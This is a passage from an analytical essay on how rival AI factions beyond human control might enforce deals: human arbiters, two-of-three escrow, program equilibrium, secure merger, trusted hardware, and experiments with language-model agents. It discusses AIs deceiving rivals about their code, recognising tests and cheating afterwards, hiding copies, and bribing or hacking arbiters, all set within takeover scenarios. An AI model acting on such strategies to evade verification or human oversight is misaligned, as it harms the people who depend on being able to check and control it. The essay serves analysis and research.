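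That condition is awkward for Yudkowsky, who stresses elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* that nobody understands what happens inside today's AI systems or knows how to give them particular goals. Rival AIs built in the same way would face the same problem in trying to understand each other or build a successor. He would probably answer that superintelligences would overcome it. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does so with 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. But the AIs in the 2026 scenario are never entirely confident that they gave Consensus-1 the goals they intended.

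*Cooperation with and between AGIs* predicts a delay of unknown length before AIs cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky describes. An AI's values may not fit into a formula that others can merge with their own, and it might deceive others about what code it is running. The essay also argues that evolution selected people heavily for modeling each other, while developers will probably emphasize this skill less in AIs. This reason looks weaker now that AIs learn from so much human writing, but predicting what another system will say is still much easier than proving what it will do.

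AIs might not turn to human courts during this period either. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese system first cooperate by forming a joint organization in which each depends on the other. Neither can seize power alone, so both keep their promises without a judge or an enforcer. The arrangement would fail as soon as either could manage without the other, and it doesn't extend to Elara-3, which may soon be strong enough to defeat them both. Human arbiters would be most useful in cases like this, where rivals don't need each other enough to stay honest and can't yet build an enforcer they would both trust.

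## The case for a divided role in which humans judge and machines enforce

AI systems that can't yet build an enforcer they both trust may still have plenty of force, but they lack a shared view of when to use it. On the middle view, human judges would decide whether somebody had broken a deal, and machines would enforce the ruling. The other AI factions might punish the offender, or software might pay out a deposit accordingly.

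Having humans judge and machines enforce requires much less of people than running a court with police to enforce its rulings. The judges would need neither the strength to punish a powerful AI nor sole control of its money. But their rulings would have no effect unless the machines had a reason to act on them.

### A court with no power of its own

In 2012, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model of law without a state to enforce it. In it, one seller deals separately with two buyers over repeated rounds. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller sometimes gets a chance to save money by delivering something the buyer considers worthless. Nobody can fine the seller, so the buyers' only punishment is to refuse to buy for a round. This hurts them too, because buying is worthwhile even from a seller who sometimes cheats.

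Suppose the price is 10, doing the job properly costs the seller 6, and the goods are worth 20 to a buyer. Each honest sale then earns the seller 4. If everyone values the next round 10% less than the current one, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 3.6, which is less than the 6 it saved by cheating. A boycott by both buyers costs the seller 7.2, which is enough to deter cheating.

Each buyer therefore has to help punish wrongs done to the other, but the two may disagree about what counts as a wrong. A late delivery might ruin a factory that keeps no spare parts but hardly affect a buyer with a full warehouse. Hadfield and Weingast assume that others can't easily work out a buyer's private standard. If each buyer boycotts only over what it considers wrong, it will often boycott alone, and the seller will keep cheating. Letting the victim announce that it was cheated doesn't help either,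 because the seller has no way to predict which actions will bring a complaint and so avoid them.

Their solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It has no power to enforce its rulings and rules only when a buyer complains. Both buyers boycott the seller if the institution finds the conduct wrongful, and neither does otherwise. Before making a delivery, the seller can use the institution's public rules and past decisions to predict how it would rule.

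The buyers also need a reason to carry out the boycott, since it won't undo the harm. Suppose an undeterred seller would cheat a particular buyer in one round out of five. That buyer then expects 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 per round, so it gives up 6 by sitting out a round. It still has a reason to take part, because if it buys during a boycott, the others conclude that the institution no longer serves its interests, and the seller stops fearing a joint boycott.

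Let r be the share of wrongs, by this buyer's own standard, that the institution also condemns. Deterring them is worth 0.2 × 20 × r = 4r per round, or 36r over all later rounds after discounting. The buyer gains from joining the boycott when

36r > 6,

so r only has to exceed one-sixth. A buyer could think that the institution overlooks most wrongs and still do well to support it. The seller, however, must expect both buyers to take part. If each joins with a probability of only 80%, the seller's expected loss falls to 5.8 and cheating pays again.

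Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain why courts have some of their familiar features. The rules must be general and stable enough to predict, and one recognized body must settle what they leave unclear. The institution must be neutral, so neither buyer can offer its own judgment as the standard. It should also listen to the parties, because they know things about their deals that it doesn't. In the model, these features matter because they keep the punishers coordinated, not because anyone cares about fairness.

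The result proves that such an order can exist but does not explain how rivals would establish one. It also assumes that everyone reads the rules the same way. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that ambiguity would soon weaken the arrangement, because a buyer who fails to boycott may simply have interpreted the rules differently.

Applying the model to AI factions requires at least three of them, one to break a deal and two others whose joint refusal to trade would hurt it. A human court could tell those two when to act. The model is also troubling for people, because if two buyers are enough for an effective boycott, the rules don't have to protect a third. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of an elite that punishes wrongs done to its own members but ignores those done to peasants. People could end up in the peasants' position even if all the judges were human.

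### How a ruling can settle a dispute between two rivals

When there are only two factions, nobody else can join a boycott, but a ruling might still change what the factions do by changing what each expects of the other. Richard McAdams argues in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that law can work this way by creating a focal point for both sides, independently of penalties or respect for authority.

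The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a bystander directing traffic after the lights fail at a junction. The bystander has no authority and can't punish anyone. But when a driver sees the bystander stop him and wave the other car through, he expects that car to go, so his best choice is to wait.

This works when each side wants to get its way but both consider a fight the worst outcome. The Hawk-Dove game describes such disputes. Each player either insists or yields, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

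| | The other yields | The other insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You yield | 1 | 0 |
| You insist | 2 | −1 |

Each side should yield if it expects the other to insist, and insist if it expects the other to yield. A public ruling in favor of one side gives both a reason to expect that side to insist.

A side that can win a fight with small losses has no such reason to yield. Suppose two factions dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 60 by fighting, whoever wins. With even odds, fighting is worth 50 − 60 = −10, so a faction that expects the other to resist does better to give in. A faction with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain 10 from the fight, so it will press its claim whatever the court decides. Focal points are therefore most useful between factions of similar strength.

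### What happened in the experiments

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had students play this game with the payoffs above paid in dollars. Of the 103 students, eight served as leaders and the rest played about nine rounds, each against a new anonymous opponent. In some sessions, a message before each round recommended that one player insist and the other yield. Players were free to ignore it.

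| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
| --- | --- |
| No message | 51% |
| A spinner | 65% |
| A leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| A leader chosen for a high quiz score | 76% |

The first row shows how often players who received no message happened to make the choice a message would have recommended. Even the spinner had a clear effect. The leaders had a larger effect than the spinner, but the difference was statistically significant only for leaders with high quiz scores. McAdams and Nadler found no detectable difference between the two kinds of leader. Players also judged opponents who followed the message to be fairer than those who ignored it.

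These rates are too low for rivals who could badly damage each other, because a ruling would still leave a high chance of war, which in the game means that both players insist. If both players independently follow a message 76% of the time, that happens in 0.76 × 0.24 = 18% of games, compared with 25% if they choose at random. The real figure may have been somewhat lower, because players were more willing to follow advice to yield than advice to insist.

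These messages did not mention law, but *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) tested a legal rule directly, using an imaginary dispute over a cat. Each of 361 online participants imagined having adopted a kitten that was then stolen and sold to an innocent buyer called Morgan. The participant and Morgan each had to either insist on keeping the cat or give in. If both insisted, a friend looking after the cat would send it to a distant shelter, which might put it down.

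Some participants learned that both sides knew of an old court case that made Morgan the owner. They also learned that the police and courts would do nothing about it. Of these participants, 27% insisted, compared with 44% of those who heard that no court had decided the question.

In another version, the friend would give the cat to a responsible stranger if both insisted. The payoffs made insisting the better choice whatever Morgan did, so there was nothing to coordinate. The court case had almost no effect: 64% insisted with it and 66% without it. This suggests that the law worked by changing what people expected of Morgan, not by making them feel obliged to obey.

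The evidence for this explanation is only moderate. The difference between the law's effects in the two versions was not statistically significant, and the cat was hypothetical. The 97 participants who said they had chosen what was deserved paid almost no attention to the law, even when the cat might die. An AI convinced that something was rightfully its own might pay equally little attention to the law.

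### An escrow the arbiter cannot empty

A deposit puts more pressure on a defaulter than an expectation does, but an arbiter who holds it alone might keep it. A two-of-three escrow prevents this by locking the deposit in a digital currency so that moving it takes any two of three secret keys. In the trade between systems A and B, A would hold one key, B another and the human arbiter the third. Suppose again that B has posted a bond of 7.5.

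| Situation | Keys used | What happens to the bond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B agree that the deal went well | A and B | B gets it back |
| They disagree, and the arbiter rules for A | Arbiter and A | A receives it |
| They disagree, and the arbiter rules for B | Arbiter and B | B gets it back |
| The arbiter tries to take it | Arbiter | It stays locked |
| The arbiter disappears, and A and B agree | A and B | They divide it as they like |
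| The arbiter disappears, and A and B disagree | None | It stays locked |
| The arbiter colludes with A | Arbiter and A | They can take all of it |

If both sides are satisfied, the arbiter has nothing to do and doesn't need to know the terms of the deal. In a dispute, the arbiter hears both sides and signs a payment to the winner. The winner adds the second signature, so the loser can't block the payment.

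An arbiter who goes silent causes more trouble than the table shows. B wants its 7.5 back and A loses nothing by waiting, so A could demand most of the bond in exchange for its signature, even if B had kept every promise. If A had also posted a deposit, both would lose by waiting, and each would hope the other gave in first, much as in Hawk-Dove.

The rivals can guard against this by naming a substitute arbiter in advance. They could also have the software release the bond automatically after a deadline, but they would then have to choose who gets it. Returning it to B would give B an incentive to stall, or to pay the arbiter to do nothing, after defaulting, and sending it to A would give A the same incentive after B has done its work.

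Two-of-three escrow doesn't prevent collusion. The arbiter and A can take B's whole bond whatever B has done, and A can offer the arbiter any share of it. An arbiter whose fee is at most 3.25 might find half of the 7.5 bond attractive. After a default, B can likewise pay the arbiter to help it recover a bond that A should receive. The arbiter could also extort money from an honest B by threatening to side with A.

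This is still better than having an arbiter hold the money alone, because the arbiter now needs an accomplice to steal it, and the accomplice can later expose the arbiter. A rival could also steal the arbiter's key, which would give it the two keys it needs. For an AI that is good at breaking into computers, this might be easier than bribery.

Machine enforcement also has to be trustworthy. A faction that controlled most of the computers running the currency might be able to rewrite the record of who owned what, no matter which keys the others held.

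### What institutions for AI agents would need

Decisions about boycotts and deposits depend on knowing who did what. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the legal system assumes this is known for people and companies, which have registered names and addresses, but that AI agents have no comparable system. A boycott achieves little if the offender can return under another name.

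Hadfield and Koh see two main ways to hold an agent accountable. One is to register it to a person or company that answers for everything it does. This might be unfair or ineffective if the owner can't foresee or control the agent's actions. The other is to give agents standing of their own, as corporations have. The agents would then need assets that a court, or "comparable digital institution", could seize. A two-of-three escrow would meet part of that need, since the assets would already be within the arbiter's reach.

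Hadfield and Koh also discuss licenses for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and approved platforms where others could monitor them. They are less certain about how long to keep records of bad behavior. Records let future partners avoid a cheat, but a permanent blacklist might exclude an agent that broke a contract by accident. Agents may also be able to falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that when players can do this, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they last only a moderate time. AI factions might be very long-lived, so a record that none of them could alter would be especially valuable.

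*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way of combining human law with machine enforcement. Every AI system would be registered as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or organizations, and would carry digital legal documents stating what it may do. Software would check the system's actions against these documents as it acts, taking into account current legislation, regulations and court decisions. The paper argues that ordinary legal processes are too slow for AI agents and usually deal with their conduct only afterwards.

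In this design, human judges would influence an AI's actions mainly through their decisions in earlier cases. This is faster than asking an arbiter to rule on each dispute, but it means machines would do much of the work of applying the law. Blycha and colleagues include practical testing of the system among the open questions. They also want organizations to admit only registered agents. This resembles the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model, since a public institution would tell private parties whom to exclude.

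None of these authors argues that rival AI factions outside human control would choose human judges. Hadfield and Weingast, like McAdams and Nadler, were explaining law among people. Hadfield and Koh write about AI agents in markets, and Blycha and colleagues tie every agent to a legal person. Someone could build the middle view from parts of their work, but that work doesn't show that AIs would accept the arrangement.

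It is unclear whether AIs would respond to a focal point as people do. Hadfield and Koh report a 2025 study in which language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. A trusted public signal might help in that kind of game, but only if the models followed it. Newer models may behave differently.

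### Does the signal have to come from people?

The spinner is a problem for the case for giving humans this role. It had no authority and no knowledge of the dispute, but it still moved players from 51% to 65%. If rivals need only a public signal, they could use a random number and save the cost of a court.

A random signal can decide who gets a disputed resource, but it can't police a deal. A spinner would penalize an honest B as often as one that had defaulted. In the bond condition, q would equal e, so no bond of any size would deter cheating. A spinner would also fail in Hadfield and Weingast's model, because a seller can't avoid doing wrong if a later spin decides what counts as wrong. The signal has to depend on what the parties did, and they have to be able to predict it.

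A machine judge might meet both requirements, so the argument for a human judge needs another basis. Schelling thought precedent could make an outcome stand out. If people in a place have always given way to smokers, for example, a visitor who knows this will expect the next smoker to insist. According to McAdams and Nadler, law also tends to attract more attention than rival messages, because it is better publicized and people see it as legitimate. If the law has settled disputes before, people have more reason to expect others to follow it again.

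Some of this could carry over to AIs. Systems trained on human writing have probably read many of the same statutes and court decisions, and each can expect its rival to have read them too. A new code written for AIs would lack this shared background, and the rivals would first have to agree on its contents. McAdams and Nadler describe a similar difficulty among people who fish in the same bay. They may all want to stop overfishing but disagree on whether to limit the number of licenses, the size of each catch or the length of the season. AI factions might likewise agree that they need a judge but disagree on which one, and an existing court would give them an obvious place to start.

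But there are many human courts. A faction built in the United States and one built in China might each see its own country's courts as the natural choice, and would then have to bargain over which to use. They might settle on a third country's courts or on international arbitration, which businesses already use when neither side trusts the other's courts.

Precedent also favors the arbiter the parties used last. If rival AIs took a few small disputes to a machine judge and were satisfied, each would begin to expect the other to go back to it. Human law would then lose much of the advantage of its longer history.

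## Can AI systems bind themselves to each other without a third party?

Two rival AIs would not need a judge, human or machine, if each could prove in advance that it would keep its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to find ways to do this, whereas the argument for human courts rests on the assumption that they can't yet. Game theorists have shown that it is possible in theory, but under assumptions that today's neural networks and computer chips only partly meet.

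### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose systems A and B instead have to act at the same time. The table shows what each side gains or loses, with A's payoff first.

| | B delivers | B does not deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delivers | 4, 4 | −6, 10 |
| A does not deliver | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by not delivering, whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Delivering counts as cooperating, and not delivering counts as defecting.

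Suppose each system leaves the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Both sides submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both deliver and each side earns 4. If A switches to any other program, B's program detects the difference and defects, which leaves A with 0 at best. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone.

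In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used the term "program equilibrium" for a stable outcome among players who submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. The program is a commitment device, which makes breaking a promise impossible or unprofitable. It works without a judge or any prospect of future trade.

The weakness is that the two programs have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the other copy defect against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world full of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Each program could carry a list of other programs to cooperate with, but somebody would have to choose them in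 advance.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues used proofs about a program's behavior instead of comparing program texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it never cooperates without proof that the other program will too.

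When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate anyway, for a surprising reason:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find the proof and would therefore cooperate.
3. So if the statement "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. Anyone can establish this much just by reading the two programs.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself.
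5. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts only on proofs of cooperation. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. They also don't need unlimited time, since a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

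FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 10 instead of 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

Trusting programs can do badly in other ways. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. They matched it against a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any valid proof into another of equal length. The two proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs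 always make opposite choices. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, the trusting program must be the one that cooperates. In the exchange between A and B, it would lose 6 while its rival gained 10.

A program can also avoid the need for identical code by running the other program to see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other would normally never finish. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. If the probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such programs relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

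Proof-based programs are much further from practical use. Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, so instead of running their programs, Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do. Their computer-checked proofs, most of which AI agents wrote, come to about 159,000 lines, although most of the programs are only a few lines long. Some pairings remain unresolved because the outcome depends on an open problem about how long certain proofs must be.

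### Secure merger

In 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed that two AIs could enforce their agreements by merging. He built on Tim Freeman's suggestion for how an AI could prove what code it runs. The AI's rival would help build a replacement machine and check that it ran the promised code. The old AI would then hand over everything it owned to the new machine and shut down. In a secure merger, both AIs would give their resources to the same new machine, running code they had both approved, and then shut down.

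Dai compared this to a court enforcing a contract, except that the AIs would do it "without a trusted third party" and could perhaps be surer that nobody would cheat. In the example, one machine would both own the datacentre and design the chip, so there would be no separate B to default.

Dai conjectured that AIs could make the same deals by reading each other's code as by merging. AIs that could do this would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and a group of machines running one procedure is much like a single machine in several places.

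### Which deals the machines could enforce

Readers of Dai's proposal worked out which deals a merger could support. In their model, each side submits a joint plan and a fallback. The merged machine carries out the joint plans if they match, and otherwise each side uses its fallback. They concluded that, when the sides can make random choices, a merger can stabilize any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it can guarantee itself alone. Tennenholtz had already proved a similar result for programs that read each other's code.

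In the exchange, either side can guarantee itself 0 by refusing to deliver. The table shows some plans they might agree on.

| Joint plan | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Can it be stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither delivers | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both deliver | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Both deliver 80% of the time, only B delivers 20% | 5.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both deliver 60% of the time, only B delivers 40% | 6.4 | 0 | Yes, just |
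| Both deliver 50% of the time, only B delivers 50% | 7 | −1 | No |

B would reject the last plan because it could do better by refusing to deliver. Under the other plans, if one side backs out, the other falls back to delivering nothing, so backing out earns at most 0.

Random choices matter because some games reward unpredictability. Suppose A can guard one of two sites and B can attack one. If B can find out in advance which site A will guard, B can attack the other. If A chooses at random, it guards the attacked site half the time, even if B knows its method.

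The unequal plans also require a lottery that neither side can rig. A merged machine could easily run one. Two separate programs could each pick a number from 0 to 4 and add them. If the sum is divisible by 5, only B delivers. The chance of this is 20% as long as at least one program picks at random and neither sees the other's number first. If A sees B's number before choosing, it can make the sum divisible by 5 every time, so the programs would have to reveal their numbers simultaneously or use cryptography.

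### Enforcement does not choose the deal

The first four plans can all be stable, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Dai accepted this and said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. A later suggestion was for the merged AI to maximize a weighted sum of what the two original AIs wanted. The rivals would then have to bargain over the weights, or over the odds in a lottery that sets them.

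The power to make binding commitments can even make bargaining harder. Suppose A publishes a program that will deliver only under a plan that gives A 6 and B about 0.67. If B has made no commitment, it is better off accepting than getting nothing. But if B publishes a program at the same time that will deliver only under a plan equally skewed in B's favor, the plans don't match and both lose a profitable trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and can rule out any recourse when the stakes are high.

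Courts don't usually choose people's deals for them, but an arbiter could propose a division as a focal point even if machines handled all the enforcement.

### Reading a neural network

The proofs assume that each side can understand the other's code. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and a rival that had all of them would still struggle to predict the model's behavior. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and such models. They hope that research into the inner workings of neural networks will reveal features that other agents can use to predict what a model will do.

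They also prove that if this fails, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. When each side can always change what its program does without changing anything the other side can observe, neither program can reward honesty or punish cheating, so neither A nor B would deliver in their exchange.

Testing a model from the outside works only if the model can't distinguish a test from real use. A rival that recognizes the tests can pass them all and cheat afterwards.

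In practice, a rival might be able to learn some things about another system but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight short programs in a prisoner's dilemma. They varied how much each program learned about which of the eight it was facing, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which one), and how sure it had to be that its opponent deserved cooperation. When programs had to be 80% sure, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at an information level of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48, where the information was about the programs' behavior. An information level of 0.14 was enough when the required certainty was 50%, but programs that had to be completely certain needed full information.

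How sure a rival needs to be depends on the stakes. In the exchange, A gains 4 if B's program is genuine and loses 6 if it is fake, so A should deliver only if it is more than 60% sure. If a fake could make A lose 1,000, A would have to be 99.6% sure. Partial knowledge of a neural network might therefore support ordinary trade long before it could support a merger. The simulation probably makes even trade look easier than it would be, because its programs faced opponents from a known set of eight, while a real rival could be running almost any program.

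Two neural networks could avoid the problem by delegating the deal to a short program that both can read. But the program can commit either side only to actions it controls. It could release a payment, for example, but it couldn't make system B spend three weeks doing honest design work.

### Proving which program is running

An AI system that can read the code its rival displays still needs to know that this code controls the rival. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, could help. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones already use them to protect fingerprint checks and secret keys, and cloud companies offer them to customers.

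To produce the proof, the chip usually computes a short digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. If anyone has altered the program, the fingerprints won't match. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that applies this method to AI agents. Omega's fingerprint covers an agent's entire software configuration, and the agent includes the fingerprint in its messages so that others can check it before working with the agent.

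*NDAI Agreements* (2025) shows how this could replace a contract. An inventor who shows a buyer an idea risks the buyer using it without paying, so in the paper's model the inventor reveals nothing and no sale takes place. If AI agents for both sides run inside a protected environment, the buyer's agent can examine the idea, and the buyer learns only what the final result reveals. B could offer A its chip design this way, and A could keep the design only after paying.

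A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it will do. For a neural network, a matching fingerprint proves only that its billions of numbers haven't changed. This makes Tennenholtz's exact-copy test possible for neural networks, since two rivals could delegate a deal to identical networks and check that the fingerprints match. But they would first have to trust the network they had chosen, and it is hard to tell from a network's numbers what it will do.

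The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists Intel, AMD and ARM designs among the main kinds of protected environment, and describes the proof they produce as impossible to forge in software. But a faction that extracted the secret key from the chip itself could sign a false fingerprint, and so could a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the key.

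Rivals who rely on these chips therefore still rely on a third party, the company that makes the chips and vouches for their keys. That company doesn't hear disputes, but either side could try to bribe it or break into its systems. This could do more damage than a corrupt judge, because a stolen master key might undermine every deal that depended on the company's chips.

If one faction made the chips itself, the other would have no reason to trust the signatures. The factions could instead supervise the manufacturing together, as Freeman suggested, but each would need to be able to detect flaws the other had hidden in the design.

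### Copies and resources outside the deal

A chip can prove that it is running a certain program, but it can't rule out a different program running somewhere else. System A could let system B verify a version of A that will never attack, while an unverified copy in another datacentre prepares to do so. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises the same problem for promises to forget information, since an AI agent could keep a hidden copy unless technology prevented it. One remedy it discusses is a program that can run only once and provably deletes its secrets. This could protect a secret that has never left the program, but it can't show that a rival has no other copies of itself.

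Hidden resources cause similar trouble in a merger. Suppose A and B each have 100 units and build a machine that serves them equally. If A secretly keeps 20 units, the machine gets only 180, and A still receives half the benefit. A ends up with 110 units and B with 90. A could also use its hidden units against the machine later. To rule this out, B would have to know everything A owns, including its claims on other parties and any promises they have made to it.

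A bond requires much less knowledge than a merger. If B has deposited 7.5 units with an arbiter, A only needs to know that B would rather get the deposit back than break the agreement. A doesn't need to know how many copies of B exist or what else they own. This is an advantage for ordinary trades, whether people or machines hold the money. A bond helps less with a promise not to attack, because the gain from a successful attack could exceed any deposit.

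### The moment of handover

A commenter on Dai's proposal objected that one of the two AIs, A or B, must hand over its resources first. Dai replied that the merged machine could protect whichever did so. If only A transferred its resources, the machine would act exactly as A would have, and if only B did, it would act as B would have. It would carry out the joint plan only after both had transferred everything, so neither AI could lose by keeping its promise.

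With neural networks, the simplest way to make the machine act as A would have is to put a copy of A inside it. B would then have to be sure that the copy couldn't take over the machine after the merger. The two AIs would also have to be able to check whether a transfer had happened, which is fairly easy for a digital currency but much harder for factories, or for the loyalty of people and other AIs working for one side.

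Another suggestion was to transfer resources gradually and openly. If each side handed over 1% at a time and stopped as soon as the other did, a cheat could gain only about 1%. This works well for money but less well for power, because a much stronger side could stop partway through and still win, as with the chips in AI 2027.

### Experiments with agents that read code

Experience with real programs has been less encouraging than the theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions a 2013 tournament in which programs played a prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's code. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

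Language models are better at predicting from code whether a program will cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless text. Newer models would probably do better, but these strategies came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader.

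In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds each, in either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Between matches, the agents could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

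The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. But the programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents soon settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. This is cooperation through repeated dealings, which doesn't require reading code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that only maximized their score displaced the other two types. The experiment gave every agent its opponent's true code, so it didn't test whether rivals could verify the code for themselves.

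Groups of agents have also cooperated outside such games. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, but these agents all belonged to one developer and were not rivals.

### Experiments with contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games where individual and common interests conflict, and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. They told each model to maximize its own points.

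One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A contract could make a lone defector pay 2 to the other player, leaving the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the other player did.

Players can instead let a mediator choose for them, under rules they know in advance. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone, so nobody who delegates can be cheated. This achieves much the same result as Tennenholtz's program, but neither player has to read the other's code.

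The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which proposal to use. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
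| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their own past play | 0.32 | Not measured |
| New partners, with a longer record that includes their past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators worked best at first, but repeated play worked almost as well once the weaker models had become rare. Reputation worked poorly, and slightly worse when the models had more information about past behavior. Rivals that often deal with the same partner may therefore not need an enforcer, but one is more useful to rivals that keep dealing with new partners.

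Tewolde and colleagues did not test whether the models could bind themselves without a third party, because the software running the games acted as one. It tracked every move, collected every payment and carried out the mediator's rules without error, and nobody could bribe it. The models could write useful contracts and usually accepted them when the software guaranteed enforcement.

Outside a test, the rivals would have to find such an enforcer, and for deals about physical goods it would also have to learn what had happened. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that commitment devices could either connect agents to existing escrow services and legal contracts or be new systems designed for agents. The first option is available now, but it depends on people to hold the deposits and enforce the contracts. For rivals that distrust each other, the second would require a program that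 both could understand and a machine that both believed was running it.

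## Would strong parties obey a weaker arbiter?

A human arbiter could not force either of two powerful AI factions to accept a ruling, but strong parties have relied on weak outsiders before. Medieval Genoa hired foreigners to govern clans that had private armies, and in 1981 Iran and the United States used Algeria as an intermediary. Economists have also modeled the judges of medieval trade fairs as record keepers with no power to punish anyone. The strong parties had different reasons to comply in each case, and different things eventually went wrong.

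### Genoa hires an outsider

Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, were at the center of Genoa's politics in the twelfth century. In *Building a State* (2006), the economic historian Avner Greif argues that they kept the peace before 1154 because each feared the other's soldiers. Genoa grew rich by winning trading privileges in foreign ports, but every new privilege also made control of the city more valuable, so each clan had to spend more on arms to deter the other. The clans therefore stopped seeking privileges that would have been profitable. Pisa, which had only one dominant clan, acquired many more privileges than Genoa despite having at most 60% of its population.

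In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened the whole city of Genoa. Its clans began to cooperate, because seizing the city was worth less if the emperor might take it next. They won privileges all around the Mediterranean. When the threat receded in 1164, they had a much richer city to fight over, and civil war broke out the same year.

In 1194 a later emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an invasion of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up a rival government. The emperor's agent then proposed that an outsider, called a podestà, run the city. Both clans joined the campaign on those terms. The first podestà died during the campaign, and the Genoese chose another without asking the emperor, who refused to recognize him. The Genoese went on hiring podestàs until 1339.

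A podestà served as Genoa's military commander, judge and administrator, usually for one year. He brought his own judges and soldiers, but too few soldiers to defeat the Genoese.

### Strong enough to tip the balance, too weak to rule

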